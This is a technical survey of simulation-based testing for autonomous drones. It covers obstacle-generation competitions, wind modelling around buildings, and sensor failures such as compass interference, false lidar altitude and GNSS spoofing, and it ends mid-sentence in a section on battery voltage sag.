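Since 2024, researchers have competed to find difficult obstacle layouts for a simulated PX4 drone. The Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop runs the competition with ICST, an international software testing conference. Under ICST's call for the 2026 edition, entrants submit programs that change the size and position of obstacles until the drone crashes or strays far from its path. The missions are fixed, and no language model plans them.

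The competition tests PX4-Avoidance, an add-on that uses a camera to steer around obstacles. PX4's ordinary mission mode flies straight between waypoints, so the results apply only to drones that use the add-on.

Each test places box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 metres. The organisers count it as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of one, a threshold that earlier researchers chose with the size of the drone in mind. A pass closer than 0.25 metres earns 5 points, one closer than 1 metre earns 2, and one closer than 1.5 metres earns 1. Because repeated runs can differ, the organisers simulate each test three times and average the results. The score is:

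10 × average points / (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes)

A test with two obstacles, 5 points and a four-minute flight scores 3.1. Adding a third obstacle that has no effect on the flight lowers the score to 1.4, so simpler layouts score higher under the formula.

Suppose the drone comes within 2.4 metres of the nearest obstacle. A search program might move that obstacle by a metre, simulate the flight again and find that the distance has fallen to 1.7 metres. Both flights pass the test, but the second is closer to failing, so the program keeps the change and tries another. If the test oracle reported only "pass" or "fail", both flights would get the same result and the program would have no basis for keeping the change.

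### Filtering layouts before the full simulation

One full simulation takes several minutes, and the 2025 and 2026 rules allowed each program only 100 per mission. A program can use its simulations better by discarding unpromising layouts before simulating them.

*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the program that won both 2025 competitions. The program places one obstacle across the drone's planned path, with a third of its length on one side and two-thirds on the other. The drone tends to go around the shorter side. The program places a second obstacle nearby, at right angles to the first, where the drone will turn back towards its goal. This forces the drone into an S-shaped path between the two.

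A simplified simulator then estimates the drone's path. It draws the two boxes as the drone's camera would see them and passes the image's depth data to the planning algorithm that PX4-Avoidance uses. It leaves out the flight controller and most of the physics. In each step, which represents a tenth of a second, the drone moves up to 0.3 metres towards the next planned point, or less if it has to turn sharply. Only layouts with a small enough predicted distance go to the full simulator. The simplified simulator can miss failures that depend on momentum, such as a drone swinging wide in a turn.

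Shrinah and Eder report that the simplified simulator is about ten times as fast as the full one. On their computer, it planned a step in about 8 milliseconds and immediately started the next, while the full simulator plans once every 100 milliseconds.

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) built their next program, described in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, around a neural network that needs far less computing than a full simulation. The network takes ten numbers describing two box-shaped obstacles and predicts how close the drone will come to one. They trained and checked it on 2,716 full simulations of a mission with one straight leg. For any other mission, the program shifts and rotates one of the legs to match that straight leg. It keeps the obstacle layouts with the smallest predicted distances, replaces some with more varied layouts that still look dangerous, and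 runs the final selection in the full simulator.

About 10% of the original 2,716 tests were dangerous (265), compared with 42% of the 900 simulations that the filtered program could use (375). At those rates, finding one dangerous test takes 10.2 simulations without the network and 2.4 with it, so the network saves 7.8 simulations per dangerous test. It would therefore need to find about 346 dangerous tests to save as many simulations as the 2,716 used to build it. The experiment found 375, only slightly more than that, although the group can reuse the network on later missions. This calculation assumes that the unfiltered rate would have been the same on the new missions.

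The network's predictions were less accurate on missions unlike the one it was trained on. Its typical error was 0.5 metres on the original mission and 0.71 metres on another that crossed the obstacle area once. On missions that crossed the area two and three times, the error was 1.35 and 1.46 metres, almost as large as the 1.5-metre threshold. The group simulated only the layouts that the program had selected, so the experiment doesn't show how many dangerous ones it discarded. Those missed layouts could matter more than the 42% to an operator checking one particular mission.

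### The 2026 competition

The organisers' data record, *UAV Testing Competition 2026* (2026), covers four missions. Shrinah and colleagues rescored the entries on three of them and added their own program, so the table below isn't the official ranking. The variety scores have no natural unit, but a higher score means more variety.

| Program | Dangerous tests among those scored | Variety of obstacles | Variety of flight paths | Combined rank (lower is better) |
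|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 6.9 to 10.7 | 3.1 to 4.1 | 5.50 |
| Shrinah and colleagues' program | 58 of 60 | 16.9 to 39.1 | 1.4 to 2.7 | 6.50 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 4.7 to 16.7 | 14.4 to 39.6 | 8.25 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 2.7 to 3.0 | 1.0 to 4.3 | 9.75 |

Shrinah and colleagues' program produced the highest number of dangerous tests, 58, and the most varied obstacles. But the drone flew similar paths in many of the tests, so they may expose only a few weaknesses. The group suggests that the program kept its obstacles too small and too close to the planned path. TLQD found far fewer dangerous tests, but its flights differed much more from one another.

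These results show how hard it is to define good coverage. In 2025, the organisers measured variety by how much the obstacles overlapped between tests, and in 2026 they added the variety of the flight paths. Neither measure counts the separate weaknesses that the tests reveal. The similarity score that Duvvuru and colleagues used for AutoSimTest's scenarios has the same problem. It runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, and the averages for the five uses were between 0.24 and 0.54. But scenarios with different descriptions, such as the flood and the smoke, could test the same ability. Grouping failures by cause, as Chambers and colleagues did with SaFUZZ's failing runs, would be more informative than either kind of score.

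### Harder versions of a real flight

A search that rewards close passes can produce layouts that no drone would encounter outdoors. Surrealist, the fourth program in the table, starts from the log of a real flight to keep its layouts closer to reality. According to *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), Surrealist first adjusts simulated obstacles to reconstruct the recorded flight, then changes them to make the flight harder. Both phases use an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best layouts found so far.

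*Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2024) reports that using real flight logs made the simulated tests more realistic and representative. This supports Surrealist's starting point, but it is weaker evidence that a real drone would fail in the harder versions of those tests, because there are no recorded flights to compare them with.

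The reconstruction could also match the real flight path despite containing errors. If the simulated drone turns more sharply than the real one, Surrealist might compensate by placing an obstacle half a metre from its true position, and every harder version would then start with both errors. Measuring the real obstacle's position and comparing it with the reconstruction would reveal the misplacement. An operator could also try a few of the harder layouts outdoors with soft obstacles, much as Chambers and colleagues retried SaFUZZ's faults on a real drone.

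### Hesitation as a warning sign

The distance to the nearest obstacle shows how close a flight came to failing, but the drone's steering may give an earlier warning. Khatiri and colleagues studied this in simulated flights that used PX4-Avoidance to steer around obstacles. They defined decision uncertainty as inconsistent, unsteady or contradictory steering commands within a short time. For example, the avoidance system might send the drone left, then right, then left again in front of a gap.

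Four almost identical layouts, differing only slightly in the position of one obstacle, illustrate the idea. In two of them, the drone keeps a safe distance, flying steadily in one and hesitating obviously in the other. In the remaining two, it gets too close, again flying steadily in one and hesitating in the other, and the hesitant flight ends in a crash.

Across the two datasets, 64% to 89% of unsafe moments followed substantial uncertainty, and 50% to 74% of uncertain decisions led to an unsafe moment. Uncertainty is therefore a useful warning, but some unsafe moments occur without much of it beforehand.

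The group built a monitor called Superialist around an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal steering signals. It reconstructs unfamiliar signals badly, and a large error triggers an alarm. Superialist detected uncertainty well, with 90% to 95% of its alarms correct, but was less good at predicting danger. At best, 74% of its alarms preceded an unsafe moment, and it caught 87% of unsafe moments. Khatiri and colleagues designed the flights to challenge the avoidance system, so a larger share of alarms would probably be false in ordinary flights, where danger is rarer.

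On average, the first sign of uncertainty came 46 seconds before the drone was within 1 metre of an obstacle. At that first sign, the drone was about 3.6 metres from the obstacle, which it would cover in just over a second at 3 metres per second. The long warning time must come from drones that slowed down, turned or circled near the obstacles. In the warehouse mission, PX4 flies straight at the wall without the avoidance add-on. Its commands would be perfectly consistent, so this kind of monitor would probably give no warning.

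The measure could still improve a rehearsal. If the drone keeps a safe distance in a simulated flight but hesitates, the operator could repeat the flight several times, since the next run might end differently.

### When one model writes the plan and the tests

AutoSimTest's mission agent writes the mission, so the system tests the drone's software rather than an operator's plan. An operator could replace that mission with their own generated plan and let the other agents create the surroundings. But if the same model writes both the plan and the tests, it might leave the same hazard out of both. For example, a model that leaves the ground's elevation out of the warehouse plan may also set the simulated ground at sea level, where the faulty plan works.

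Suppose a model overlooks a hazard in 20% of its plans and fails to test for it in 20% of its scenarios. If the two mistakes are independent, 4% of missions have a fault that the tests can't reveal, but if they always occur together, 20% do.

Duvvuru and colleagues didn't measure this effect. The experiments with CLG and AeroEval come closer to measuring it, but they tested models as judges of flights rather than as writers of tests. CLG did much worse when a single model instance filled both roles. With AeroEval, judges from two companies approved at least one of the same bad flights, so changing the model doesn't remove every shared mistake.

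Directly measuring how much a model's tests tend to miss its own planning mistakes would require two models and a set of plans with known faults, some written by each model. Both models would write test scenarios for all the plans. If each model's tests caught 50% of the faults in its own plans and 70% of those in the other's, the 20-point difference would show the size of the effect.

AutoSimTest's incident database should help, because it adds hazards the model might leave out. A search can help too, since nobody has to know in advance which value will cause trouble. In the faulty warehouse plan, the drone flies 80 metres above sea level and the roof is 30 metres above the ground, so the drone's clearance over the roof is 50 metres minus the ground's elevation.

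If a mission used the wrong altitude frame, raising the ground from sea level to 10 metres would reduce the drone's clearance from 50 metres to 40. A search would then keep raising the ground and find a collision once it reached 50 metres. With the correct frame, the clearance would stay at 50 metres. The search can find this error only if elevation is among the values it can change, and the competition programs vary only the obstacles.

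## DroneWiS: simulating wind around buildings

AutoSimTest's mission over New York specified a wind of 15 metres per second, and AirSim applied it equally everywhere, even directly behind buildings. In a real city, buildings block the wind in some places and speed it up in others. DroneWiS calculates these differences before the simulated flight. Neither DroneWiS nor the related wind research involves a language model, but both are relevant here because wind can ruin a generated plan as easily as a hand-written one.

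### What wind does to a small drone

A multirotor hovering in wind has to lean into it, so that part of its thrust opposes the drag, the force of the air pushing it along. Drag on the body grows with the square of the airspeed, which is the drone's speed relative to the air. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) gives the figures for a simulated quadrotor weighing 2.59 kilograms, with an effective drag area of 0.038 square metres and a tilt limit of 35 degrees. In a wind of 10 metres per second, the drag is

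½ × 1.225 × 0.038 × 10² ≈ 2.3 newtons

where 1.225 is the density of air in kilograms per cubic metre. Gravity pulls the drone down with 25.4 newtons, so it has to tilt by about 5 degrees. At 20 metres per second, the drag is four times as large and the tilt is about 20 degrees. At about 28 metres per second, the drone reaches its tilt limit, and any stronger wind carries it away.

At 35 degrees, the rotors also need 22% more thrust than in still air to hold the drone's height. A heavily loaded drone may not have that much thrust in reserve. Once its motors reach full power (saturation), it can't hold both its height and its position.

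These angles are slightly too small because they leave out rotor drag. Folk (2026), in *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation*, explains that a blade moving into the wind meets faster air than one moving away from it, and that the imbalance produces drag on small drones even at low airspeeds.

Wind also makes a return trip longer. Suppose a drone flies 2 kilometres out and 2 kilometres back at a fixed airspeed of 10 metres per second. In still air this takes 400 seconds. With a 6 metre-per-second wind along the route, the drone covers the ground at 4 metres per second in one direction and 16 in the other, which takes 500 + 125 = 625 seconds. The tailwind can't make up for the headwind because the drone spends much less time in it. For a distance *d* each way, an airspeed *v* and a wind *w* along the route, the total time is

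*T* = (2*d*/*v*) / (1 − (*w*/*v*)²)

At 9 metres per second of wind, the same trip takes 35 minutes, and at 10 the drone never completes the upwind leg. A crosswind of 6 metres per second lengthens the trip to 500 seconds, because the drone has to point partly into the wind.

A drone whose autopilot holds a fixed ground speed would still finish in 400 seconds. But on the upwind leg it would need an airspeed of 16 metres per second and would meet over two and a half times the drag it would in still air.

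### The wind in standard simulators

Gazebo's *WindEffects Class Reference* describes its wind as a "uniform worldwide model". Wind speed and direction can fluctuate over time but are the same everywhere in the scene. *Add Wind simulation* (rajat2004, 2020) gave AirSim a single wind vector for the whole scene. ArduPilot's *Using Simulation Parameters to Control the Simulation* lists settings for wind direction, speed and turbulence. The drone maker Parrot's simulator offers a little more. *About simulated wind* shows how to add a second wind that turns through a full circle every 60 seconds.

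In a constant uniform wind, the drone settles into a steady tilt, but near buildings the wind can change within a few metres. *Urban Wind Effects on UAV Operations in Building-Dense Low-Altitude Airspace* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how wind speeds up around walls and roof edges, changes direction in the streets and forms wakes, the disturbed air behind buildings. Some of the air that hits a wall turns upward. In the earlier warehouse mission, the field would lie in the building's wake whenever the wind blew from the launch point.

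Cao and colleagues calculated the wind over Shanghai and Beijing and estimated how far it would push a light drone towards buildings or the ground. The effect was usually small but much larger in a few places, mostly at lower altitudes. These were not always the windiest places, because a small push matters more near a wall. The lowest layer they studied was 60 metres up, and their 20-metre grid cells were too coarse to show the flow around the corner of a single house.

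The wind's effect also depends on the drone. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) calculates that a wind of 8 metres per second accelerates a 27-gram drone at about 8 metres per second squared, but a 0.83-kilogram racing drone at only about 0.5. Gazebo approximates the force from the drone's mass and its speed relative to the wind. If the force is proportional to mass, as this description suggests, both drones would accelerate equally unless the user adjusted a scaling factor.

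Sometimes a simulator applies no wind even when the user has configured it. In the PX4 forum thread *Unable to simulate wind via make px4_sitl gz_x500_windy*, a user launched the standard "windy" scene, and the drone hovered perfectly still. Another user, in *Wind Effects in Gazebo*, changed the wind setting and saw the new value in Gazebo's messages, but the drone did not visibly react. A third user reported in *Does AirSim support ArduPilot wind settings?* that ArduPilot's wind settings had no effect when AirSim was the simulator.

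An operator can check whether the simulated wind acted on the drone by looking at its tilt in the trace. If the drone hovers level in a supposed wind of 10 metres per second, the simulation ran in still air.

### How DroneWiS calculates the wind

Zhang and Agrawal (2024), in *DroneWiS*, describe the tool as part of a larger test platform built on AirSim. The user chooses a real place by its coordinates, along with the wind's speed, direction and type, such as steady or turbulent. DroneWiS then works in four steps:

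1. The platform downloads the buildings and terrain from Google Earth and loads them into the Unreal game engine.
2. DroneWiS divides the space into cubes with 1-metre sides. In each cube, it traces lines between the centres of opposite faces. If something blocks any of the lines, it marks the cube as solid.
3. OpenFOAM, an open-source program for fluid dynamics, calculates how the wind flows around the solid cubes. The result is a wind speed and direction for every empty cube.
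4. DroneWiS stores these values in a database indexed by position. During the flight, the simulator repeatedly looks up the wind at the drone's location and applies the corresponding force.

The fluid calculation takes far longer than the scan, but it doesn't slow the flight because it runs beforehand. Because the wind data is separate from the flight simulator, Gazebo could use it too.

The method simplifies building shapes and the wind's effect on the drone. A sloping roof becomes a staircase of 1-metre blocks. The simulator looks up one wind value for the whole drone, so the wind can't push harder on one rotor than on another. Zhang and Agrawal don't give the formula that turns wind into force, and they list more realistic forces as future work.

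### Two flights compared with uniform wind

Zhang and Agrawal tested DroneWiS in two scenarios and repeated each with AirSim's uniform wind. In the first, the drone circled a tower on Saint Louis University's campus in a gusty wind of 10 metres per second. With DroneWiS, the air split around the tower and pushed the drone further off its circle on the far side. The flight path was smoother with AirSim's wind.

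The second scenario recreated an accident reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2022. A drone took off between two buildings of different heights, which sheltered it at first. When it climbed higher, strong wind blew it off course and it crashed. Zhang and Agrawal set the wind to 20 metres per second. In DroneWiS, the drone took off with little trouble, then flew chaotically once it reached roof height. In AirSim, the wind acted on it from takeoff, and it drifted away in a smooth curve.

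The comparison shows that the two wind models produce different flights. The paper doesn't report a mission that passed in uniform wind and failed in the computed wind, and it gives no pass criteria, distances from the planned path or number of repeated flights. Only real flights could show which model is more accurate, and Zhang and Agrawal say their results still need this validation.

The take-off accident suggests how a uniform wind could mislead an operator. If the operator measured 3 metres per second at the sheltered launch point and used that value for the whole simulation, the simulated mission would succeed, but the real drone would meet the full wind at the roofline. If the operator used 20 metres per second everywhere, AirSim would also show the danger, although at the wrong height. A uniform wind set to the highest speed on the route is therefore a reasonable first test of whether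 the drone can hold its position, but it can't test how the drone handles the sudden change in wind at the roofline.

### Starting from a weather forecast

In DroneWiS, the user chooses the wind. *A fast and automated approach for urban CFD simulations* (Suárez-Vázquez, Varela Ballesta et al., 2025) takes it from a weather forecast instead. The program it describes builds a model of a city from laser-scanned heights and land-registry outlines, giving each building a flat roof. It represents plants as rougher ground, which slows the wind near the surface. The forecast gives the wind 10 metres above the ground, and a standard formula extends it to other heights at the edges of the model. Fluid dynamics software then calculates the average wind between the buildings.

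The group compared the result with readings from a weather station on a university campus in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, at about 9 a.m. on a series of days. The table shows agreement as the concordance correlation coefficient, which equals 1 when every prediction matches its measurement. Unlike ordinary correlation, it drops if the predictions are consistently too high or too low.

| Source of the wind data | Agreement on speed | Agreement on direction |
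|---|---|---|
| OpenMeteo, corrected after the event | 0.853 | 0.985 |
| MeteoGalicia, forecast from the start of the day | 0.726 | 0.934 |
| AEMET, forecast from the start of the day | 0.627 | 0.959 |

The OpenMeteo row shows how well the city model works when its input is nearly right, but an operator planning a flight has only a forecast, as in the other two rows. Those forecasts tended to overestimate wind speed, which is the safer error. The test used only one station, so it can't show whether the model was accurate at the building corners and in the wakes where a drone would have the most trouble.

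The group then calculated the forces on a drone flying down a street in Madrid. The direct method moves a detailed model of the drone through the whole simulated city. Their faster method calculates the city's wind once, records it along the route and replays it in a small virtual wind tunnel. The drone stays in one place in the tunnel, so the program subtracts the drone's velocity from the wind's. For example, if the drone flies north at 10 metres per second in still air, the tunnel blows air at it from the north at 10 metres per second.

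The wind tunnel method took less than two hours, including about 20 minutes for the city, while the direct method took more than a day. The sideways and lifting forces were nearly the same, but the drag was consistently higher in the direct method. The group suggests that the coarser wind data in the tunnel could be one reason. Both methods are simulations, so their agreement doesn't show that either matches a real drone. In both, the drone follows its route exactly, whatever the wind. They therefore calculate the force an autopilot would have to resist, but a rehearsal would still have to test whether it could.

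### Comparisons with measured wind and real flights

Newer experiments have taken measurements with real air and real drones, mostly indoors. *WESPR* (Habib, Manjunath and colleagues, 2026) used a 3 by 1.8-metre arena with household fans and polystyrene boxes. Its program calculates the wind around the boxes in about five seconds and plans a route through the calmer air. The calculated wind differed from anemometer readings in 17 zones by average errors of between 0.3 and 0.5 metres per second. The fans produced 0.7 to 5.5 metres per second, depending on the setting and distance, so an error of 0.5 is small near a fan but large on the other side of the arena.

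They then flew a Crazyflie, a drone weighing about 30 grams, five times along each route with the fans on. On average, the wind-aware routes reduced the drone's largest deviation from its path by 35.6% compared with the shortest routes. The group had designed the arenas so that the shortest route was also the windiest, which favoured their method.

The wind calculation was also very rough. It covered only one horizontal slice, so it had no updraughts, and it treated the air as far more viscous than it is. The simulation's Reynolds number, which falls as viscosity rises, was 250, compared with about 80,000 for a 40-centimetre box in a real wind of 3 metres per second. This rough map of the wind was apparently enough for choosing a calmer route, but the experiment didn't test whether it could predict how far the drone would stray, as a rehearsal would have to do.

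Folk flew a Crazyflie among model buildings at NASA's Ames Research Center, in front of a wall of 1,134 separately controlled fans. To his knowledge, these were the first free flights in a wind tunnel with real obstacles in the air stream. A small computer predicted the surrounding wind and planned the route quickly enough to control the drone. This type of computer is suitable for use in flight, but the tiny drone did not carry it in these tests. The recorded flights would also make a good test for tools like DroneWiS, because someone could simulate the same model buildings and compare the simulated and real paths.

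Outdoor evidence about full-size drones near buildings is harder to find. *The Design of Autonomous UAV Prototypes for Inspecting Tunnel Construction Environment* (2024) reports real hovering and straight-line flights at several wind strengths. The drone swayed more as the wind increased but still reached its target. The tests did not compare this swaying with a simulation.

### How realistic does the wind have to be?

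Huang's experiments suggest that detailed wind isn't always worth the effort. He simulated hovering drones in five kinds of wind. The simplest was no wind at all, followed by single gusts that rise and fall smoothly:

*w*(*s*) = (*w*ₘ/2) × [1 − cos(2π*s*/*d*)]

Here *s* is the distance the drone has travelled into the gust, *d* is the gust's length, and *w*ₘ is its peak speed, which the drone meets halfway through. The third kind was random turbulence with a realistic mix of large and small fluctuations. The fourth added whirls and sudden fronts, and the fifth came from a detailed fluid simulation of wind over open ground.

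The table shows how often the 0.83-kilogram racing drone crashed. Five of the controllers were neural networks, one trained in each of the five winds, so their results appear as a range.

| Test wind | Five trained networks | Standard controller with settings from a 27-gram drone | Geometric controller tuned for this drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–8% | 0% | 0% |
| Single gusts | 2–6% | 100% | 0% |
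| Random turbulence | 0–8% | 100% | 0% |
| Turbulence with whirls and fronts | 0–8% | 100% | 0% |
| Detailed fluid simulation | 0–14% | 100% | 0% |

The standard controller's settings were wrong for a drone 30 times as heavy. The drone hovered perfectly in still air but crashed in every kind of wind. For a rehearsal, the forum users' lack of wind is therefore more worrying than unrealistic wind would be, because even the simplest gust would have revealed the fault.

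On the 27-gram drone, the choice of training wind made more difference. In random turbulence with a mean wind of 8 metres per second, the drone crashed in 36% to 58% of flights, depending on the network. Huang concludes that modelling wind in detail matters most for drones that the wind easily pushes around. For heavier and more powerful ones, he recommends spending the effort on modelling the motors and sensors.

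This advice is useful for open ground, but Huang simulated wind without buildings and his drones only hovered, so it may not apply to a mission that passes a metre from a roof edge. He also worked only in simulation, so he couldn't measure how much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from the wind and how much from the motors.

### The wind on the day

Even with a perfect city model, the simulated wind would contain the forecast's errors. On one day in the Santiago comparison, the wind changed direction at about 9 a.m., and two of the three services mistimed the change and gave the opposite direction. That error would put each building's wake on the wrong side. In the return-trip example, wind 20% stronger than forecast would lengthen the flight from 625 seconds to 831.

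An operator can allow for this by rehearsing in several winds. Cao and colleagues calculated 16 directions for each city and scaled the results to different wind speeds, so they didn't need a new fluid calculation for each speed. Calculating five directions around the forecast, at 20 minutes each, would take under two hours on a setup like that of Suárez-Vázquez and colleagues.

A calculated average also leaves out gusts. Cao and colleagues cite a simulation study by Vuppala and colleagues of an aircraft flying on its wings, in which using average winds led to underestimates of its sideways movement. To allow for gusts, Cao and colleagues add 3.5 standard deviations to the average speed. With an average of 6 metres per second and a standard deviation of 1.2, the test wind would be 10.2 metres per second, enough to briefly push back the drone in the return-trip example. The method gives a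 strong wind to test against, but it doesn't show how quickly the gust arrives.

The drag model may also be wrong. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) describes simulations of Phoenix, a drone that takes off vertically and cruises on wings. The paper reports that its aerodynamic figures come mostly from hovering, that its wind model does not fully represent gusts, and that its tests did not cover motor delays or saturation.

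For a multirotor, the operator can measure steady drag by flying at a constant speed on a calm day and reading the tilt from the trace. Suppose the 2.59-kilogram quadrotor tilts by 8 degrees at 10 metres per second instead of the 5 degrees its model predicts. Its effective drag area would then be about 0.058 square metres, and it would reach its tilt limit in a wind of about 22 metres per second instead of 28. *RotorPy* (2023), a simulator Folk helped develop, was checked in a similar way against fast Crazyflie flights. A constant-speed test doesn't show how quickly the motors respond to a gust, so the operator would have to measure that separately, for example on a thrust stand.

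## GPS loss, faulty sensors and battery drain

Even in light wind, a drone can have an accident if its sensors give it wrong information, as two cases show. Neither case involved a language model, but a drone flying a generated mission relies on the same kinds of sensors. A rehearsal can show the effects of a sensor fault only if the simulator can produce the fault and the tester turns it on.

### A compass error at Wallsend

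On 13 December 2019, two pilots were surveying a construction site in Wallsend, in north-east England, with a DJI M600 Pro, a six-rotor drone that weighed 12.8 kilograms with its camera. According to *DJI M600 Pro* (2020), the investigation report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the drone took off normally on its automatic route, but about 20 metres above the ground the controller displayed a GPS-compass error. The drone stopped climbing and drifted away at 13 knots (6.7 metres per second), the same speed as the wind.

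The pilot pressed the return-to-home button several times, but the drone didn't respond. Within about ten seconds, it disappeared behind a line of trees. It kept a constant altitude above sea level while the ground rose beneath it. It hit the roof of a house 75 seconds after the error and fell into the garden, where there was nobody.

The drone still had satellite signals. DJI analysed the log, found that the compass heading disagreed with a heading calculated from GPS, and attributed the disagreement to interference with the compass. Nobody found the source of the interference, but when the pilot launched a second drone to search for the first, its controller also displayed an interference warning.

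A drone needs to know its heading as well as its position to fly itself. If it faces east but its autopilot registers the heading as north, it will fly east when it tries to go north. The M600 therefore switched from automatic flight to a mode that holds altitude but lets the drone drift unless the pilot steers. The radio link worked throughout, so the drone would have responded to the sticks, but neither pilot used them. One of them had recovered the drone from this mode some weeks earlier, when he was already flying with the sticks.

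To reproduce the accident, a simulator would need a compass that can go wrong while GPS keeps working, along with the wind, the rising ground and the houses outside the site. Without wind, the simulated drone would hover in place. The tester would also have to leave the radio controller connected with its sticks centred, because the autopilot might respond to a lost signal with a different failsafe.

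Three real flights had gone well earlier that day, the last of them from the same spot. Repeating the mission under normal conditions, in simulation or outdoors, wasn't enough to reveal the problem. But a tester who disturbed the simulated compass could have found the drift without knowing about the interference. The AAIB found that magnetic interference also left a smaller DJI drone without a heading in Rugby in 2021. Like the first drone, it did not respond to the return-to-home command.

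### Two Amazon drones that stopped their motors in the air

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first was 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground and preparing to land when it cut power to all six propellers. The second did the same at 183 feet (56 metres).

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025) attributes the crashes to false lidar readings, which led the software to treat the drones as already on the ground. The Bloomberg article, which draws on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), also reports that an update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. DroneDJ (2025) says the update increased the lidar's sensitivity.

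The role of the rain is disputed. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and mentions neither lidar nor rain. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report states there was no rain in the area that day. An official weather record might not include a light local shower, but the false altitude reading is much better established than the rain.

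The older MK27 had one lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs that the ground pushes in at touchdown. Its software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading alone would not have been enough. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. The company said it was irresponsible to assume that they would have prevented the crashes, and told Bloomberg that it now combines several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident.

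Adding rain to a simulator might not have revealed the fault. A simulated lidar typically measures the exact distance to the nearest surface in the 3D scene and adds a little noise. If the simulator sends that distance directly to the flight software, it bypasses any code that turns raw lidar echoes into an altitude, so an error in that code would never appear.

A simpler test would leave out the rain. The tester would let the simulated drone descend, change its lidar reading to almost zero at 66 metres and check whether the motors stop. This requires only the drone's real landing logic and covers other causes of the same error. In January 2025, Amazon paused its deliveries because it had found that dust in Arizona could also interfere with the drones' altitude sensors.

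Independent random errors in the simulated lidar would not reproduce this fault well. If each landing had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false reading, the chance of two in a row would be 1 in 1,000,000. Two crashes within four minutes point to a common cause, and the drones shared the same software and the same conditions that day.

### Errors in satellite positioning

The simplest GNSS model takes the drone's true position and adds white noise, a new random error for every reading. The autopilot can average most of this away. If a single reading has a typical error of 1 metre, the average of 25 readings has a typical error of 1/√25, or 0.2 metres. Real errors are often harder to remove:

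- Multipath occurs when a signal bounces off a building before it reaches the receiver. The longer path makes the satellite seem further away. A hovering drone can get nearly the same error for many seconds, so averaging doesn't help.
- Buildings can block some of the satellites. In a narrow street, the remaining ones lie mostly along the line of the street, which makes the position least certain in the direction of the walls.
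- Jamming drowns the satellite signals in radio noise. The position becomes worse or disappears, and the receiver can often report that something is wrong.
- Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones. The receiver then reports a wrong position with full confidence.

Multipath and blocked satellites depend on the drone's location, so a simulator needs a model of the surrounding buildings or a map of signal quality to reproduce them.

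PX4 and ArduPilot both combine their sensors in a Kalman filter, a program that predicts the drone's position from its recent motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter ignores a GPS reading that is too far from the prediction. For a predicted position *p* and a measured position *z*, it rejects the reading if

(*z* − *p*)² / (*g*² × (*P* + *R*)) > 1

where *P* is the variance (the typical error squared) of the prediction, *R* is the variance of the measurement, and *g* sets how many standard deviations the filter allows. Suppose the typical errors are 0.6 metres for the prediction and 0.8 metres for GPS, and *g* is 5. The combined standard deviation is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 metre, so the filter rejects any reading more than 5 metres from its prediction.

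A sudden jump of 20 metres would fail this test. The filter would then continue without GPS, but its uncertainty would grow. Once the combined standard deviation reached 4 metres, the limit would be 20 metres and the filter could accept the same wrong position.

A gradual error can be accepted from the start. If a spoofer shifts the position by 0.2 metres per reading, at five readings a second, each step is far below the 5-metre limit. The estimate follows the false signal and is 60 metres off after a minute. A drone trying to hover would fly 60 metres in the opposite direction. The trace would show a perfect hover if it contained only the autopilot's estimate, so the test oracle has to use the simulator's true position.

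### Inertial sensors, compasses, lidar and cameras

Accelerometers and gyroscopes have random noise too, but bias is usually the bigger problem when GPS fails. A bias is an error that stays constant or changes slowly. The filter can estimate and subtract it while GPS is working. Without GPS, a remaining accelerometer bias *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. A bias of 0.05 metres per second squared produces an error of 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. A simulator with unbiased sensors would make flight without GPS look much too easy.

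Vibration can also cause a steady error in accelerometer readings. In a hover, an accelerometer reads 1 *g* (the acceleration of gravity) on average. If it can measure up to 16 *g* and a damaged motor shakes it by 16 *g* in each direction, the true values range from −15 to 17 *g*. The sensor records anything above 16 *g* as 16 *g*, so its average reading is too low. The autopilot could mistake this for a descent and make the drone climb.

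At a drone display in Durham in March 2025, one of 540 drones climbed out of its geofence to 196 metres. Its motors then cut out automatically and it landed in a hedge, 50 metres beyond the safety zone. The AAIB reports that vertical vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had caused errors in the drone's GNSS and altitude estimates. A simulator could not reproduce this failure by adding the same small noise to every flight. It would have to model vibration from a particular motor and how that vibration affects the position estimate.

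Metal parts on the drone cause a constant compass error that calibration can remove, while the magnetic field from the motor wires causes an error that changes with the throttle. Steel and power cables on the ground cause errors that depend on where the drone flies. Adding white noise to the simulated heading would reproduce none of these errors.

Lidar and camera errors also tend to affect many readings together. Rain or dust can reflect a lidar beam before it reaches the ground, and a smooth wet surface can reflect it away from the sensor. A simulator that only adds 2 centimetres of random noise to a distance of 66 metres will never produce a reading close to zero. Noise in separate pixels barely affects a camera's view of an edge, but fog or low sun can hide the edge completely.

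### Why a battery can fail before it is empty

A battery's voltage falls when the motors draw current from it, an effect called voltage sag. In the simplest model, the voltage under load is

*V* = *V*₀ − *I* × *R*

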